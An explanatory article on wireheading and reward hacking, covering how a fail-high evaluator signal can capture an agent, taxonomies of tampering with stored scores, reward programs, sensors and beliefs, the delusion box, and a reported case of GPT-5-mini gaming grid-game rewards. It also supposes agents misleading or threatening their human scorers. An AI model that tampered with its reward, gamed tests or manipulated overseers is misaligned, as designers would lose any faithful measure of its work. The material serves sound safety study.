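# Wireheading in agents with a separate reward or utility component: how a "fail high" signal can capture a designed objective

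## Agents with a separate reward or utility component

Wireheading is a failure in which an agent gets a high score by interfering with whatever produces the score, instead of doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. The idea applies to any agent, artificial or animal, that has a separate part for scoring outcomes, called the *evaluator*, and otherwise acts to raise that score. A *fail-high signal* is an evaluator output near, at or past the top of its range that occurs for reasons unrelated to the outcome the evaluator exists to detect. *Capture* is the state in which an agent's behaviour has come to serve producing such a signal at the expense of its designed objective.

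### Five parts of an agent

The forum post *Superintelligence and wireheading*, by AI control researcher Stuart Armstrong, sketches a convenient division of an agent into five modules. Module I interprets evidence and estimates the state of the world, S suggests plans, P predicts what each plan would lead to, V puts a value on the predicted result, and D decides.

A household cleaning robot, for example, might have a camera and a cleanliness score from 0 to 100, the percentage of the floor on which a program finds no dust. Component I uses the camera image to estimate that there are crumbs under the kitchen table and that the hall is clean. S proposes vacuuming the kitchen, mopping the hall or staying on the charger. P forecasts the state of the floor after each option, and V scores the forecasts, say 95, 71 and 70. In an agent that simply maximises, D just picks the option with the highest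 score, which here is vacuuming the kitchen.

V is the evaluator. I and P together make up the robot's *world model*, and S and D make up its *planner*. Armstrong meant the division as an illustration, and real systems may divide the work differently (I and P would probably share much of their code). The division still shows where the design can fail. V does not observe the floor directly. It receives a description and returns a number. D receives only that number, so it cannot distinguish a 95 caused by a clean kitchen from one caused by a fault. Armstrong also worried that a capable D might learn to game V.

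V also has two versions. The *specification* is V as the designers meant it, something like "the home is clean". The *implementation* is a dust-finding program that runs on a chip and writes its latest result to a memory cell. It is possible to overwrite the memory cell, but not the specification.

### Four numbers that people confuse

Suppose the robot learns by reinforcement. After an hour's work it receives its score as a number, called a *reward*, and a learning rule makes whatever it did before a high reward more likely next time. The reward comes after the behaviour it acts on, and the training can work even if the robot doesn't predict, represent or want it.

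A *utility function* faces the other way. It assigns numbers to possible states or histories of the world so that the agent can compare plans before acting on any of them. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the contrast formally. Write $P(s \mid a)$ for the probability, by the agent's own lights, that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $\bar r(s)$ for the reward $r$ that it expects, on average, to observe there. An agent that plans for reward picks the action with the largest

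$$\sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,\bar r(s),$$

while an agent with utility function $u$ picks the action with the largest

$$\sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,u(s).$$

The second formula does not contain the reward $r$. In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the first agent values a report of victory, while the second values winning positions on the board. Taping a photograph of a spotless floor over the cleaning robot's lens raises the first quantity without changing the second. The first formula describes an agent that forecasts its reward and plans to get it. Reinforcement learning does not require such an agent, and training by reward does not guarantee one.

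Utility functions of this sort are mainly theoretical outside games and narrow planning problems. Everitt and Hutter give two reasons. First, someone has to write $u$ down, which is hard when the task is as vague as making people happy. Second, $u$ must take the agent's internal representation of the world as input, and designers usually cannot read that representation in a neural network.

Another component is the *value estimate*, a learned forecast of future reward. A robot halfway across the kitchen has no reward yet, but it may be well or badly placed to earn one. Many reinforcement learners have a separate network for this forecast, the critic, alongside an actor that chooses what to do. DreamerV3, an agent that trains inside its own learned world model, has an actor, a critic and a reward predictor. *ARYA* (2026) describes DreamerV3's layout as the template for modern world-model systems.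 The agent in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) is similar. Its actor produces imagined sequences of events, a predicted reward scores the imagined steps, the critic estimates the reward after them, and the actor learns from the combination. A reward predictor applied to imagined states is about as close as present learning systems come to V in Armstrong's sketch, although here its output trains the actor and does not rank finished plans at the moment of choice.

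Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent design with six modules, including a separate cost module. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes this module as outputting a single number for the agent's discomfort. The module combines a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which cannot be retrained, with a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. Another module, the actor, searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest estimated total cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares the intrinsic cost to pain, pleasure and hunger. The design was only a proposal, and some details, including how to train the critic, were still undecided.

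The fourth number comes from a *reward model*, a trained network that scores a language model's answers during training. In the standard method, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

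where $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour. An AI judge can take the place of the human comparisons, and in mathematics or programming a checker such as a set of unit tests can take the place of both. When training ends, the language model usually answers its users without any of them. The evaluator belonged to the training set-up and was never a part of the finished agent.

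Developers can also use an evaluator at run time, to steer a search among candidate answers. Some training methods have no separate reward network and leave the reward implicit in the training rule. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that researchers have found similar exploitation with these methods.

Something like a value estimate may also form inside a language model without anyone installing it. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using the model's internal activity before it began its answer. The probe did about as well when it could use fewer than 1% of the neurons. They then silenced the top 1% of these neurons in a single layer of a seven-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2%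 to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried, compared with 74.6% when they silenced random neurons. Recall of facts, which they tested in only one layer, hardly changed. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones whose activity is unusually large for other reasons. The experiments also don't show whether the model ever chooses its words *in order to* raise the estimate, as it would have to for these neurons to function as V.

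So rewards, value estimates and reward models are ordinary engineering, and the general-purpose utility function is still mostly on paper.

### What counts as wireheading

Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* used the word "wirehead" for people addicted to an electric current to the brain's pleasure centre. It drew on experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats pressed a lever to receive such a current. AI researchers later applied the word to machines.

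Researchers have not agreed on what wireheading covers. Three things a cleaning robot might do to raise its score show where they differ. It might write 100 into the memory cell that holds the score. It might tape a photograph of a clean kitchen over its camera lens. Or it might hose down the kitchen, which removes the dust but ruins the floorboards. In this last case, the camera and the program correctly register that the dust is gone, but the designers never thought to include water in the score.

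Anja Heinisch proposed a broad definition, on which an agent wireheads when it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, calculated from reality, and a substitute utility, calculated from its model of reality. All three cases qualify. Overwriting the cell corrupts the substitute, the photograph corrupts the model, and in the hose case the agent exploits a substitute that was wrong from the start. Armstrong objects in *Defining AI wireheading* that this definition is too general because it covers almost every instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure.

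Armstrong's replacement definition depends on the size of what the agent manipulates. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a *narrow measurement channel* that is supposed to measure the goal, and the channel no longer measures it afterwards. Armstrong imagines an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set the reward, or builds a small pressurised dome around each barometer. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has failed its designers badly but has not wireheaded, because it has acted on the whole atmosphere, which is the scale of the goal. The hose example is not wireheading by this definition either.

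Armstrong accepts that the boundary is blurred. If the domes grew until they merged into one around the planet, the behaviour would at some point stop being wireheading, but there is no obvious place to draw the line. He also discusses CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a learning agent circled endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the course. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because hitting targets is most of what there is to do in that small world, but that similar circling for points in a rich game like SimCity would look much more like it. The uncomfortable consequence is that the verdict depends on the size of the surrounding world as well as on the behaviour.

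*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses a causal test instead of one based on size. An action aimed at the task affects what the evaluator observes only by changing the state of the world, while a wireheading action affects it by some other route. Vacuuming changes the reading by changing the floor, whereas the photograph changes it without affecting the floor. This test classifies the robot's three cases as Armstrong does, and it doesn't require a judgement about narrowness.

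A taped photograph needs a different judgement, though, because it is part of the state of the world and the camera is faithfully showing what is in front of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by asking whether the agent has pushed the relation between the observation and the *task-relevant* features of the world, here the dust, outside the range its designers intended. This test depends heavily on what the designers intended. If the robot sweeps dust under a rug, it hasn't touched the lens, yet the picture no longer shows how much dust is in the room.

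Some sources define wireheading even more narrowly. Everitt and colleagues note that "wireheading" sometimes refers to tampering with the program that computes the reward, or with its output, and they treat false inputs as a separate problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reserves the word for rewriting the reward function's source code. The introductory site AISafety.info similarly describes something reaching into the agent's head and raising a counter.

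| Sense of "wireheading" | Overwrites the stored score | Tapes a photograph over the lens | Hoses down the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gap between true and substitute utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control of a narrow measurement channel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interference with measurement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alteration of the reward program or its output | Yes | No | No |

Usage of the term "wireheading" is still shifting. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learners that relieved an internal need signal and left their task unsolved, although solving the task was optimal at every setting the experimenters checked.

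### Wireheading and reward hacking

The hose is an example of *reward hacking*. Wang and colleagues write $r^\star$ for what the developers want and $\tilde r$ for the score they train on, and define reward hacking as optimisation shifting a model towards outputs that maximise $\tilde r$ while $r^\star$ gets worse. The definition applies however the gap arose, so it covers both a long-winded answer that a reward model scores highly and an agent that rewrites its own tests. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the score, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the score. Tom Everitt prefers these terms to "wireheading", and in a comment on Armstrong's post he translated Armstrong's definition as tampering with the measurement of the goal.

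Çağatan and Zhao's experiments contain an example of each. They put language models into small text-based grid games and recorded both the reward each model saw and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares, repeatedly collecting the same reward without going round the course. This is gaming, because the game did offer a reward for that step. In a tomato-watering game, where one square makes every tomato look watered, the same model averaged 13.26 points of visible reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score, which is consistent with it exploiting what it could see instead of watering the plants.

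It is debatable whether the distinction between gaming and wireheading is useful. One reader of Armstrong's post questioned its purpose, since the remedy in every case is a reward that matches the real goal. Africa and Ting reply, in effect, that the remedies differ, because gaming requires a better score, while wireheading requires an agent that cannot tamper with its score. The robot example supports their view. A penalty for water would stop the hosing but not the use of the photograph, because the program would still be scoring a picture that shows no water or dirt. The rug case is borderline, but most cases are clearly one or the other.

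From here on, *wireheading* means getting a high evaluator output by interfering with how that output is produced. The interference can target the stored number, the program, the sensor or the people whose judgements the evaluator uses. *Tampering* means changing any of these. The hose example is reward hacking, but it is neither wireheading nor tampering.

A false 100 can also occur when every part of the robot is intact. A certain carpet pattern might make the dust-finding program report a perfect floor no matter what is lying on it. Such a pattern is an *adversarial input*, which makes an unaltered evaluator give a badly wrong output. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists adversarial inputs as a possible source of gaming. If a robot learned to unroll such a carpet in every room, the signal would have captured it without any tampering.

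## How one extreme reading takes over the choice of actions

A carpet pattern that makes a working program report a perfect floor has the same effect as a broken sensor stuck at the top of its scale. The term "fail high" comes from industrial engineers, who have long had to deal with broken sensors.

### Failing high, failing low and flipping sign

A sensor fails high if it reads the top of its scale or beyond when something goes wrong, and fails low if it reads the bottom or below. In factories and pipelines, the reading is commonly sent to the control system as an electric current, from 4 milliamps (mA) at the bottom of the measuring range to 20 mA at the top. According to a guide by the sensor manufacturer Baumer (2020), the scale starts at 4 mA instead of zero so that a cut wire, which carries no current, can't be mistaken for a reading at the bottom of the range.

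The NE 43 convention reserves some currents outside the range for reporting faults. It comes from NAMUR, an international association of automation users in the process industries. Currents from 3.8 to 20.5 mA count as measurements, which leaves a little room for values just outside the nominal range. Currents of 3.6 mA or less, or of 21 mA or more, signal a fault, and sensors should not send currents in the gaps between these ranges. According to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), the aim is to signal faults early so that control systems can limit their effects. The fault signal can be low or high. Vaisala's *Default mA output value*, a page from an instrument maker's user guide, gives 3.0 mA and 22 mA as possible settings.

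Baumer's example is a pressure sensor with a range of 0 to 400 millibars. Suppose it breaks and sends 22 mA, which would mean 450 millibars on the ordinary scale. A control system that follows NE 43 ignores the number and treats the sensor as faulty. A planner that looks for the highest pressure reading and has no such rule will rank the broken sensor's reading above every pressure in the measuring range.

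Even a controller that doesn't detect the fault behaves differently from a maximiser. A thermostat whose sensor fails high turns the heating off and leaves the room cold. That is a bad result, but the thermostat is acting to bring the reading down to a set temperature, whereas a maximiser acts to get more high readings.

A fail-high signal in an evaluator can be a valid score, and it can occur even when the hardware is working. The carpet's false 100, for example, is within the allowed range. Industrial sensors use out-of-range currents to signal a failure, but an evaluator usually has no outputs reserved for this.

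Evaluators can also fail low. If glare from the tiles makes the cleaning robot's program report 0 for the bathroom however clean it is, the robot will stop cleaning the bathroom but will still clean the other rooms. A maximiser avoids options that are scored too low and chooses among the rest, whereas a single option that is scored too high can lead it to abandon all the others.

A flipped sign is a different problem. It reverses the whole ranking, so the agent pursues whatever its designers least want. In 2019 a coding error at OpenAI flipped the sign of a language model's reward, and the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which human raters had instructions to score very low (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Flips in individual human judgements are far more common. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls them ubiquitous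 in preference data and proposes a training method that allows for them.

### The capture argument

The argument that a fail-high signal can capture an agent has four premises.

1. The evaluator's output decides what the agent does. It can do so directly, when a planner picks the option with the highest score, or through training, when a learning rule strengthens whatever came before a high reward.
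2. Some stimulus within the agent's reach makes the evaluator give an extreme output for the wrong reason.
3. Something finds that stimulus. This could be the planner's search, trial and error, an attacker or plain accident.
4. Nothing overrides the output. There is no range check, second evaluator or human supervisor that would stop the agent from acting on it.

If all four premises hold, the agent's behaviour comes to serve the stimulus instead of the designed objective. This inference is fairly safe, so anyone who rejects the conclusion for a particular system needs to say which premise fails there.

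*Universal agents and utility functions* illustrates premise 1 in its purest form by picturing AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, as trying to raise a set of bars on a screen. AIXI cannot connect the bars to anything in the world. It wants them as high as possible and will use any means it has. In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Armstrong worried that a capable deciding module could end up in much the same position, rewiring the valuing module to get high ratings and then protecting it.

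Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a common mistake that lends some support to Premise 3. Designers think of several things an agent might do, see that the highest-scoring one is also good, and conclude that the agent will do it. But the agent searches a larger set of options, which may include one that scores higher and is much worse. Testing may not reveal the problem if the agent has fewer options during development than it will have later.

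Yudkowsky's example comes from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data from its senses. Schmidhuber expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The streams look random until the key arrives, at which point they compress to almost nothing and the score rises sharply. Nothing is broken, so this is reward hacking rather than a fault. The thought experiment shows that the best-scoring option may be one that nobody considered, but it doesn't show that any particular search would find it.

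### A planner with one faulty state

Suppose the cleaning robot's scores normally run from 0 to 1, and its best cleaning plan, vacuuming the kitchen, scores 0.97. In one unusual state, the evaluator malfunctions and outputs a score of one billion. The robot picks the plan with the highest expected score, and its world model correctly predicts the evaluator's scores, including the erroneous one.

Now take a plan that has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the faulty state and scores 0 otherwise. Its expected score is

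$$10^{-6}\times 10^{9} + (1-10^{-6})\times 0 = 1{,}000,$$

which is about a thousand times the score for a clean kitchen. Any chance above roughly one in a billion would be enough to beat the honest plan. The robot therefore gives up a clean kitchen for a gamble that will almost certainly fail. It may spend its whole working life on such gambles without seeing the false reading once, so a signal can capture an agent that never receives it.

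An obvious remedy is to cap the evaluator's output at 1. The table compares plans with different chances of reaching the faulty state, again assuming a failed attempt scores 0.

| Plan | Chance of the false reading | Expected score, no cap | Expected score, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the kitchen | None | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Long shot | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| Coin toss | 1 in 2 | 500 million | 0.5 |
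| Near-certainty | 99 in 100 | 990 million | 0.99 |

With the cap in place, the robot no longer gambles on a small or 50% chance of the false reading. It will still go for the faulty state whenever its chance of getting there is above 97%, because the expected reading is then higher than 0.97.

The threshold falls if a failed attempt costs less. Suppose the robot can try for the false reading first and, if that doesn't work, still clean most of the kitchen for a score of $w$. The attempt is then worth making whenever its chance of success is greater than

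$$\frac{0.97-w}{1-w}.$$

For $w = 0.9$, the attempt needs a 70% chance of success, but for $w = 0.96$ it needs only 25%. If trying doesn't interfere with honest work, any chance is enough. So a cap protects the objective from attempts that are unlikely to succeed only to the extent that making them interferes with honest work.

Making honest plans score higher would narrow the gap between 0.97 and 1, but closing the gap completely is hard. Real plans sometimes go wrong, so their expected score usually stays a little below the maximum. A plan that reliably produces the false reading doesn't have its expected score lowered in this way.

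A cap also destroys useful information. On a current loop, it would turn 22 mA into 20 mA, making a broken sensor look like a full-scale measurement. Similarly, if valid scores lie between 0 and 1, a score of a billion is clearly a fault, but a cap turns it into a 1, which looks valid. A check like NE 43 would reject the reading instead, and the designers would then have to choose a substitute value for the planner to use. The instrument supplier ICS Schneider warns that a control system's substitute values must match the way its sensors signal a fault. A substitute of 0 would stop the planner from favoring the faulty state, but if the substitute is the last valid reading, a robot that has just scored 0.97 could keep that score by breaking its own sensor.

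Range checks can fail too. Weiss (2017), in *No standard adequately addresses instrument failure modes for security and safety*, reports several cases in which a sensor stopped working but still sent a current between 4 and 20 mA, which NE 43 does not catch. Control logic has also marked working sensors as failed. Weiss cites the rupture of the Olympic Pipeline in Bellingham, Washington, as evidence that fixing a sensor's value at "failed" can make a system less safe. So the system can still be dangerous when premise 4 is false, if the override is wrong often enough.

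An agent may never be able to detect a false reading inside the legal range from the numbers alone. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a version of this for an agent that sees only its observed rewards and knows nothing about how they might be wrong. For every possible world, there is another that produces the same observations but in which the true rewards are inverted, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. The agent has to behave the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. If a robot gets the maximum reward in a shower because the water short-circuits its sensor, it has no more reason to suspect that reward than the one it gets for baking cakes. An agent needs information from another source to override a plausible reading correctly.

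### A learner and a single spike

A learning agent can fall for a fault without predicting anything. One of the simplest learning rules keeps a value estimate for each action and, every time the agent tries the action, moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward that came back:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V).$$

Here $V$ is the value estimate for one action, not the valuing module in Armstrong's sketch. The reward is $r$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

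Suppose $V$ starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The first time the agent tries the action, a fault delivers a reward of one million, and $V$ jumps to 100,000. The fault never happens again. From then on the action pays 1 each time, while the agent has a rival action that it correctly values at 2. After $n$ more tries the estimate is

$$V_n = 1 + 99{,}999\times 0.9^{\,n}.$$

The agent's estimate for the worse action is still 2.03 after 109 tries and drops to 1.93 after 110. The agent therefore repeats that action 110 times before it switches, losing a point of reward each time.

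A spike ten times as large adds only about 22 repeats, because the estimate shrinks by a tenth at every step. Slower learning has a larger effect. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the original spike lifts the estimate to only 10,000, but the agent then needs 917 repeats to unlearn it. Occasionally trying other actions at random doesn't reduce these counts, because only repeating the faulty action lowers its estimate. If the spike came back on every hundredth try, the estimate would never fall as low as 2, and the agent would always prefer the faulty action.

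After an isolated high spike, the agent keeps choosing the same action, and the normal readings that follow correct its estimate. A low spike can prevent that correction. If the rival action, the one worth 2, once returned minus a million, its estimate would drop to about −100,000. A greedy agent would never try it again, so the estimate would stay wrong. The agent would lose a point at every step from then on, and after 111 steps its total loss would exceed the loss from the high spike.

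Designers often guard against spikes by *clipping* rewards, which means limiting them to a fixed range before the learner uses them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, mention that reinforcement learning researchers working on Atari games clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. In the example above, this would turn the million into 1, so the estimate would rise from 0 to 0.1 and the agent would go straight to the rival.

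However, the clip would turn the rival's 2 into a 1, and the learner could no longer tell the better action from the worse one. A clip at 2 would avoid this, but the designers would have to know the range of honest rewards in advance. That range can be very wide. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which really does make rare, enormous gains and losses. Clipping them would remove the agent's reason to take them into account.

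Clipping also fails when the fault stays in the same place. Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where every reward was between 0 and 1. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. One corrupt tile had a true reward of 0 but an observed reward of 1. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that also learns by updating value estimates, and made a random move 10% of the time. With one goal tile, after a million steps, its average observed reward was 0.92 and its average true reward was 0.009. Using four goal tiles made almost no difference.

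In this experiment, the false reading was only 0.1 higher than the correct one, yet the agent still lost almost everything. When the agent can return to the false reading whenever it likes, that reading only has to be the highest available. A huge reading matters when the agent is unlikely to reach it, because the size makes the gamble attractive, or when it occurs only once, because a larger spike takes longer to fade from the estimate.

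Everitt and colleagues also tried weakening premise 1. A *quantilising* agent explores, then picks at random from all the states that read above some threshold, rather than going for the highest reading. A reading of a billion therefore counts for no more than one just over the threshold. With four goal tiles, the average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one goal tile, it was between 0.05 and 0.38. The method depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, which may not hold in an open-ended search for high scores. Everitt and colleagues also describe their general version, for worlds where an agent cannot simply stay in one good state, as unsuitable for practical use.

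### How a fault differs from ordinary noise

Choosing the highest score causes trouble even if nothing is broken. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning each would be right on average, because the highest estimate tends to belong to an option that was overestimated.

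*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes figures for options that all have the same true value. The average disappointment is about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimation errors with three options, and about twice the standard deviation with thirty. Equal true values are a deliberately bad case. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to some of their simulated results, confirm that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

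The effect grows slowly with the number of options. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest of $n$ errors averages at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, notes that this bound holds even when the errors are not independent. For a million options the bound is about 5.3σ, and a more precise formula for independent errors gives a typical value near 4.8σ. For a billion options the bound is still only 6.4σ. Suppose the cleaning robot's scores have a standard error of 0.01 and it compares a million plans. On average, the winning plan's score will be too high by no more than about 0.05, so a plan scored at 0.97 might have a true value of 0.92, which still means a fairly clean kitchen.

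The curse can nevertheless change which option is chosen. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each with an estimate of its contents on the lid. One estimate, 50, is reliable. The other nine are very noisy, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so someone who trusts the estimate of 60 gets five fewer coins than the box marked 50 holds.

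Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge by Bayes' rule, which lowers high estimates, especially noisy ones. If the true scores of plans are typically around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the rule keeps 80% of an estimate's distance from 0.5. A score of 0.97 becomes about 0.88, but a reading of one billion only falls to about 800 million. The correction assumes that all errors come from the same well-behaved distribution, so it cannot attribute the billion to a fault. To handle such a reading, the designers would have to tell the agent that the evaluator sometimes breaks, or that true scores never exceed 1. NE 43 builds this kind of knowledge into control systems.

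Kwa and colleagues make the difference between noise and rare extreme errors precise using the errors' *tails*, or how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. For light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, this probability falls at least exponentially. For heavy-tailed errors it falls more slowly, and when the sum of two such errors is very large, the cause is usually one enormous error rather than two moderately large ones.

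Their theorems concern the standard way of training a language model, with a reward and a penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. If the errors in the reward are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the best policy's true quality rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high reward and an arbitrarily small penalty but are no better in true quality than the starting model.

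The second result works like the robot's long shot. The policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model but, very rarely, produces an answer with an enormous false score. Suppose the starting model would give a billion-point answer once in $10^{27}$ tries. Raising that rate to once in a million adds 1,000 to the expected reward. The penalty measures the model's drift from the starting model in units called nats, and by the approximation that Kwa and colleagues use, this change adds up to a drift of only about 0.00005 nats.

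The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them, and a bounded reward rules them out. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but they could not search all possible inputs. The reassuring half of their result also assumes that errors are unrelated to true quality, and they doubt that this holds for real errors.

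## Setting the signal by tampering with sensors, programs or stored scores

A broken sensor can give a false reading, but an agent that can reach its own sensors, programs or memory could also produce one deliberately. An agent that plans to get reward has a reason to do this, though an agent whose goals concern the kitchen floor itself may not.

### The path from the floor to the score

In the cleaning robot, the signal runs from the floor through the camera and the dust-finding program to a memory cell, where the planner or the learning rule reads the score. Textbook reinforcement learning leaves out most of this path. In the textbook model, the agent sends an action to its environment, receives an observation and a reward, and cannot change anything in between.

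Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, call an agent *dualistic* if its actions change the state of the world but have no direct effect on its observations, rewards or beliefs. An agent is *partially embedded* if its actions can directly affect at least one of these. AIXI is dualistic, but a real robot is not, because its camera and memory are physical objects in the world it acts on.

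Majha and colleagues start from AIXI and let the agent alter its own parts, a few at a time, which gives six places to interfere. The table applies each to the robot and lists the assumption that fails.

| What the agent changes | What the robot might do | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Write 100 into the memory cell | The agent cannot touch the number on its way in |
| Reward function | Replace the dust-finding program with one that always returns 100 | The scoring program stays as the designers wrote it |
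| Observation | Tape a photograph over the lens | What reaches the sensor depends only on the state of the world |
| Observation function | Rewire the camera to send a clean image of every room | The sensor works the same way whatever the agent does |
| Belief | Edit its internal map to mark every room as clean | Beliefs change only through reasoning |
| Belief update | Rewrite its reasoning so that any image counts as evidence of a clean floor | The rules of reasoning are out of reach |

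Whether a change raises the robot's score depends on the scoring program's input. In practice the program has to work from the camera image, so covering or rewiring the camera works as well as overwriting the score. If the program could somehow read the state of the floor directly, covering the lens would change what the robot saw but not its score.

Majha and colleagues credit the AI researcher Bill Hibbard with proposing to score the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. A robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by switching off its camera. This doesn't work if the robot loses points for believing there is dirt, because switching off the camera gives it no reason to think the dirt has gone. But the belief is also data in memory, and a robot that can edit its memory can mark every room as clean. Majha and colleagues think it unclear whether exact Bayesian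 reasoning would prevent this. Their own example suggests that it wouldn't, since a robot could carry out every update perfectly and then edit the memory address that holds the result.

Scoring beliefs therefore rules out the easiest trick but adds two new places to interfere. The taxonomy shows where interference would raise the signal, but not whether a given machine allows it. If nothing the robot does can alter the memory chip, premise 2 of the capture argument fails for that route, because the robot cannot produce the false reading.

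Majha and colleagues also count any action on the agent's own parts as wireheading, which is too broad. A robot that wipes a smear off its lens changes how its camera responds to the floor, but its owner would be glad it did. They concede that their definition may include some desirable cases, such as an agent improving how it collects data.

In the taxonomy, a person writes the reward function before the agent starts and then plays no further part. Many real evaluators keep using people's judgements, which the agent can also interfere with. If the robot's owner scored each room by hand, the robot could mislead the owner, keep the owner out of the kitchen, or make threats, as the AI does in Armstrong's air-pressure example. The assumption that the robot can influence the owner's verdict only by cleaning would then fail. Unlike a memory cell, though, an owner may notice the interference and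 object.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) used one imaginary device, the *delusion box*, to represent the various ways of falsifying an observation. The box sits between the world and the agent.

1. The agent chooses an ordinary action, such as driving to the kitchen, together with a program for the box.
2. The world responds to the ordinary action and sends out a true observation.
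3. The box runs the agent's program on that observation.
4. The agent receives whatever comes out, and works out its score from that.

The box initially passes everything through unchanged. The agent can then load any program and can therefore arrange to see anything. Nothing in the outside world can read the program, so nothing there can penalise the agent for using it.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents with the same kind of planner, modelled on AIXI and given unlimited computing power. The agents differ in what they score and how they weigh the future. They don't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agents have explored enough to be as confident of it as necessary.

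The *reward-seeking* agent receives its reward as part of its observation. It can program the box to replace that number with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest of the observation alone. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box being real, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

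$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that averages 0.5 needs to be two-thirds sure, and one that averages 0.97 needs to be about 97% sure. According to Ring and Orseau, this would not be prevented by Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile, because a proof that the box raises expected reward would be correct.

The *goal-seeking* agent scores 1 when it reaches its goal, and the value of reaching it halves with every step of delay. The goal is a pattern in the agent's observations, such as camera images of a clean floor in every room. If $m$ steps of faked images would satisfy the goal and cleaning would take $n$ steps, the agent prefers the box when $p$ is greater than $2^{m-n}$. For example, if faking takes two steps and cleaning takes twelve, a chance of one in a thousand is enough.

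The *prediction-seeking* agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It keeps making mistakes in a real kitchen, but it can always predict what it will see in a delusion box that shows only a blank screen. Learning that the world contains some delusion box takes fewer mistakes than learning how this particular world works, so the box becomes attractive early on, and the agent can switch to it without first understanding the kitchen.

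The *knowledge-seeking* agent starts with a large set of hypotheses about the world and tries to rule out as many as it can. An observation helps only if some remaining hypotheses predicted something else. If the agent has set the box to show a blank screen, every remaining hypothesis that includes the box predicts a blank screen, so seeing one rules out none of them and the agent learns nothing. Looking at the real kitchen does rule out some hypotheses. The other three agents score a number, a pattern or a regularity, which they can write into an observation themselves, whereas the knowledge-seeking agent scores how much it learns from an observation.

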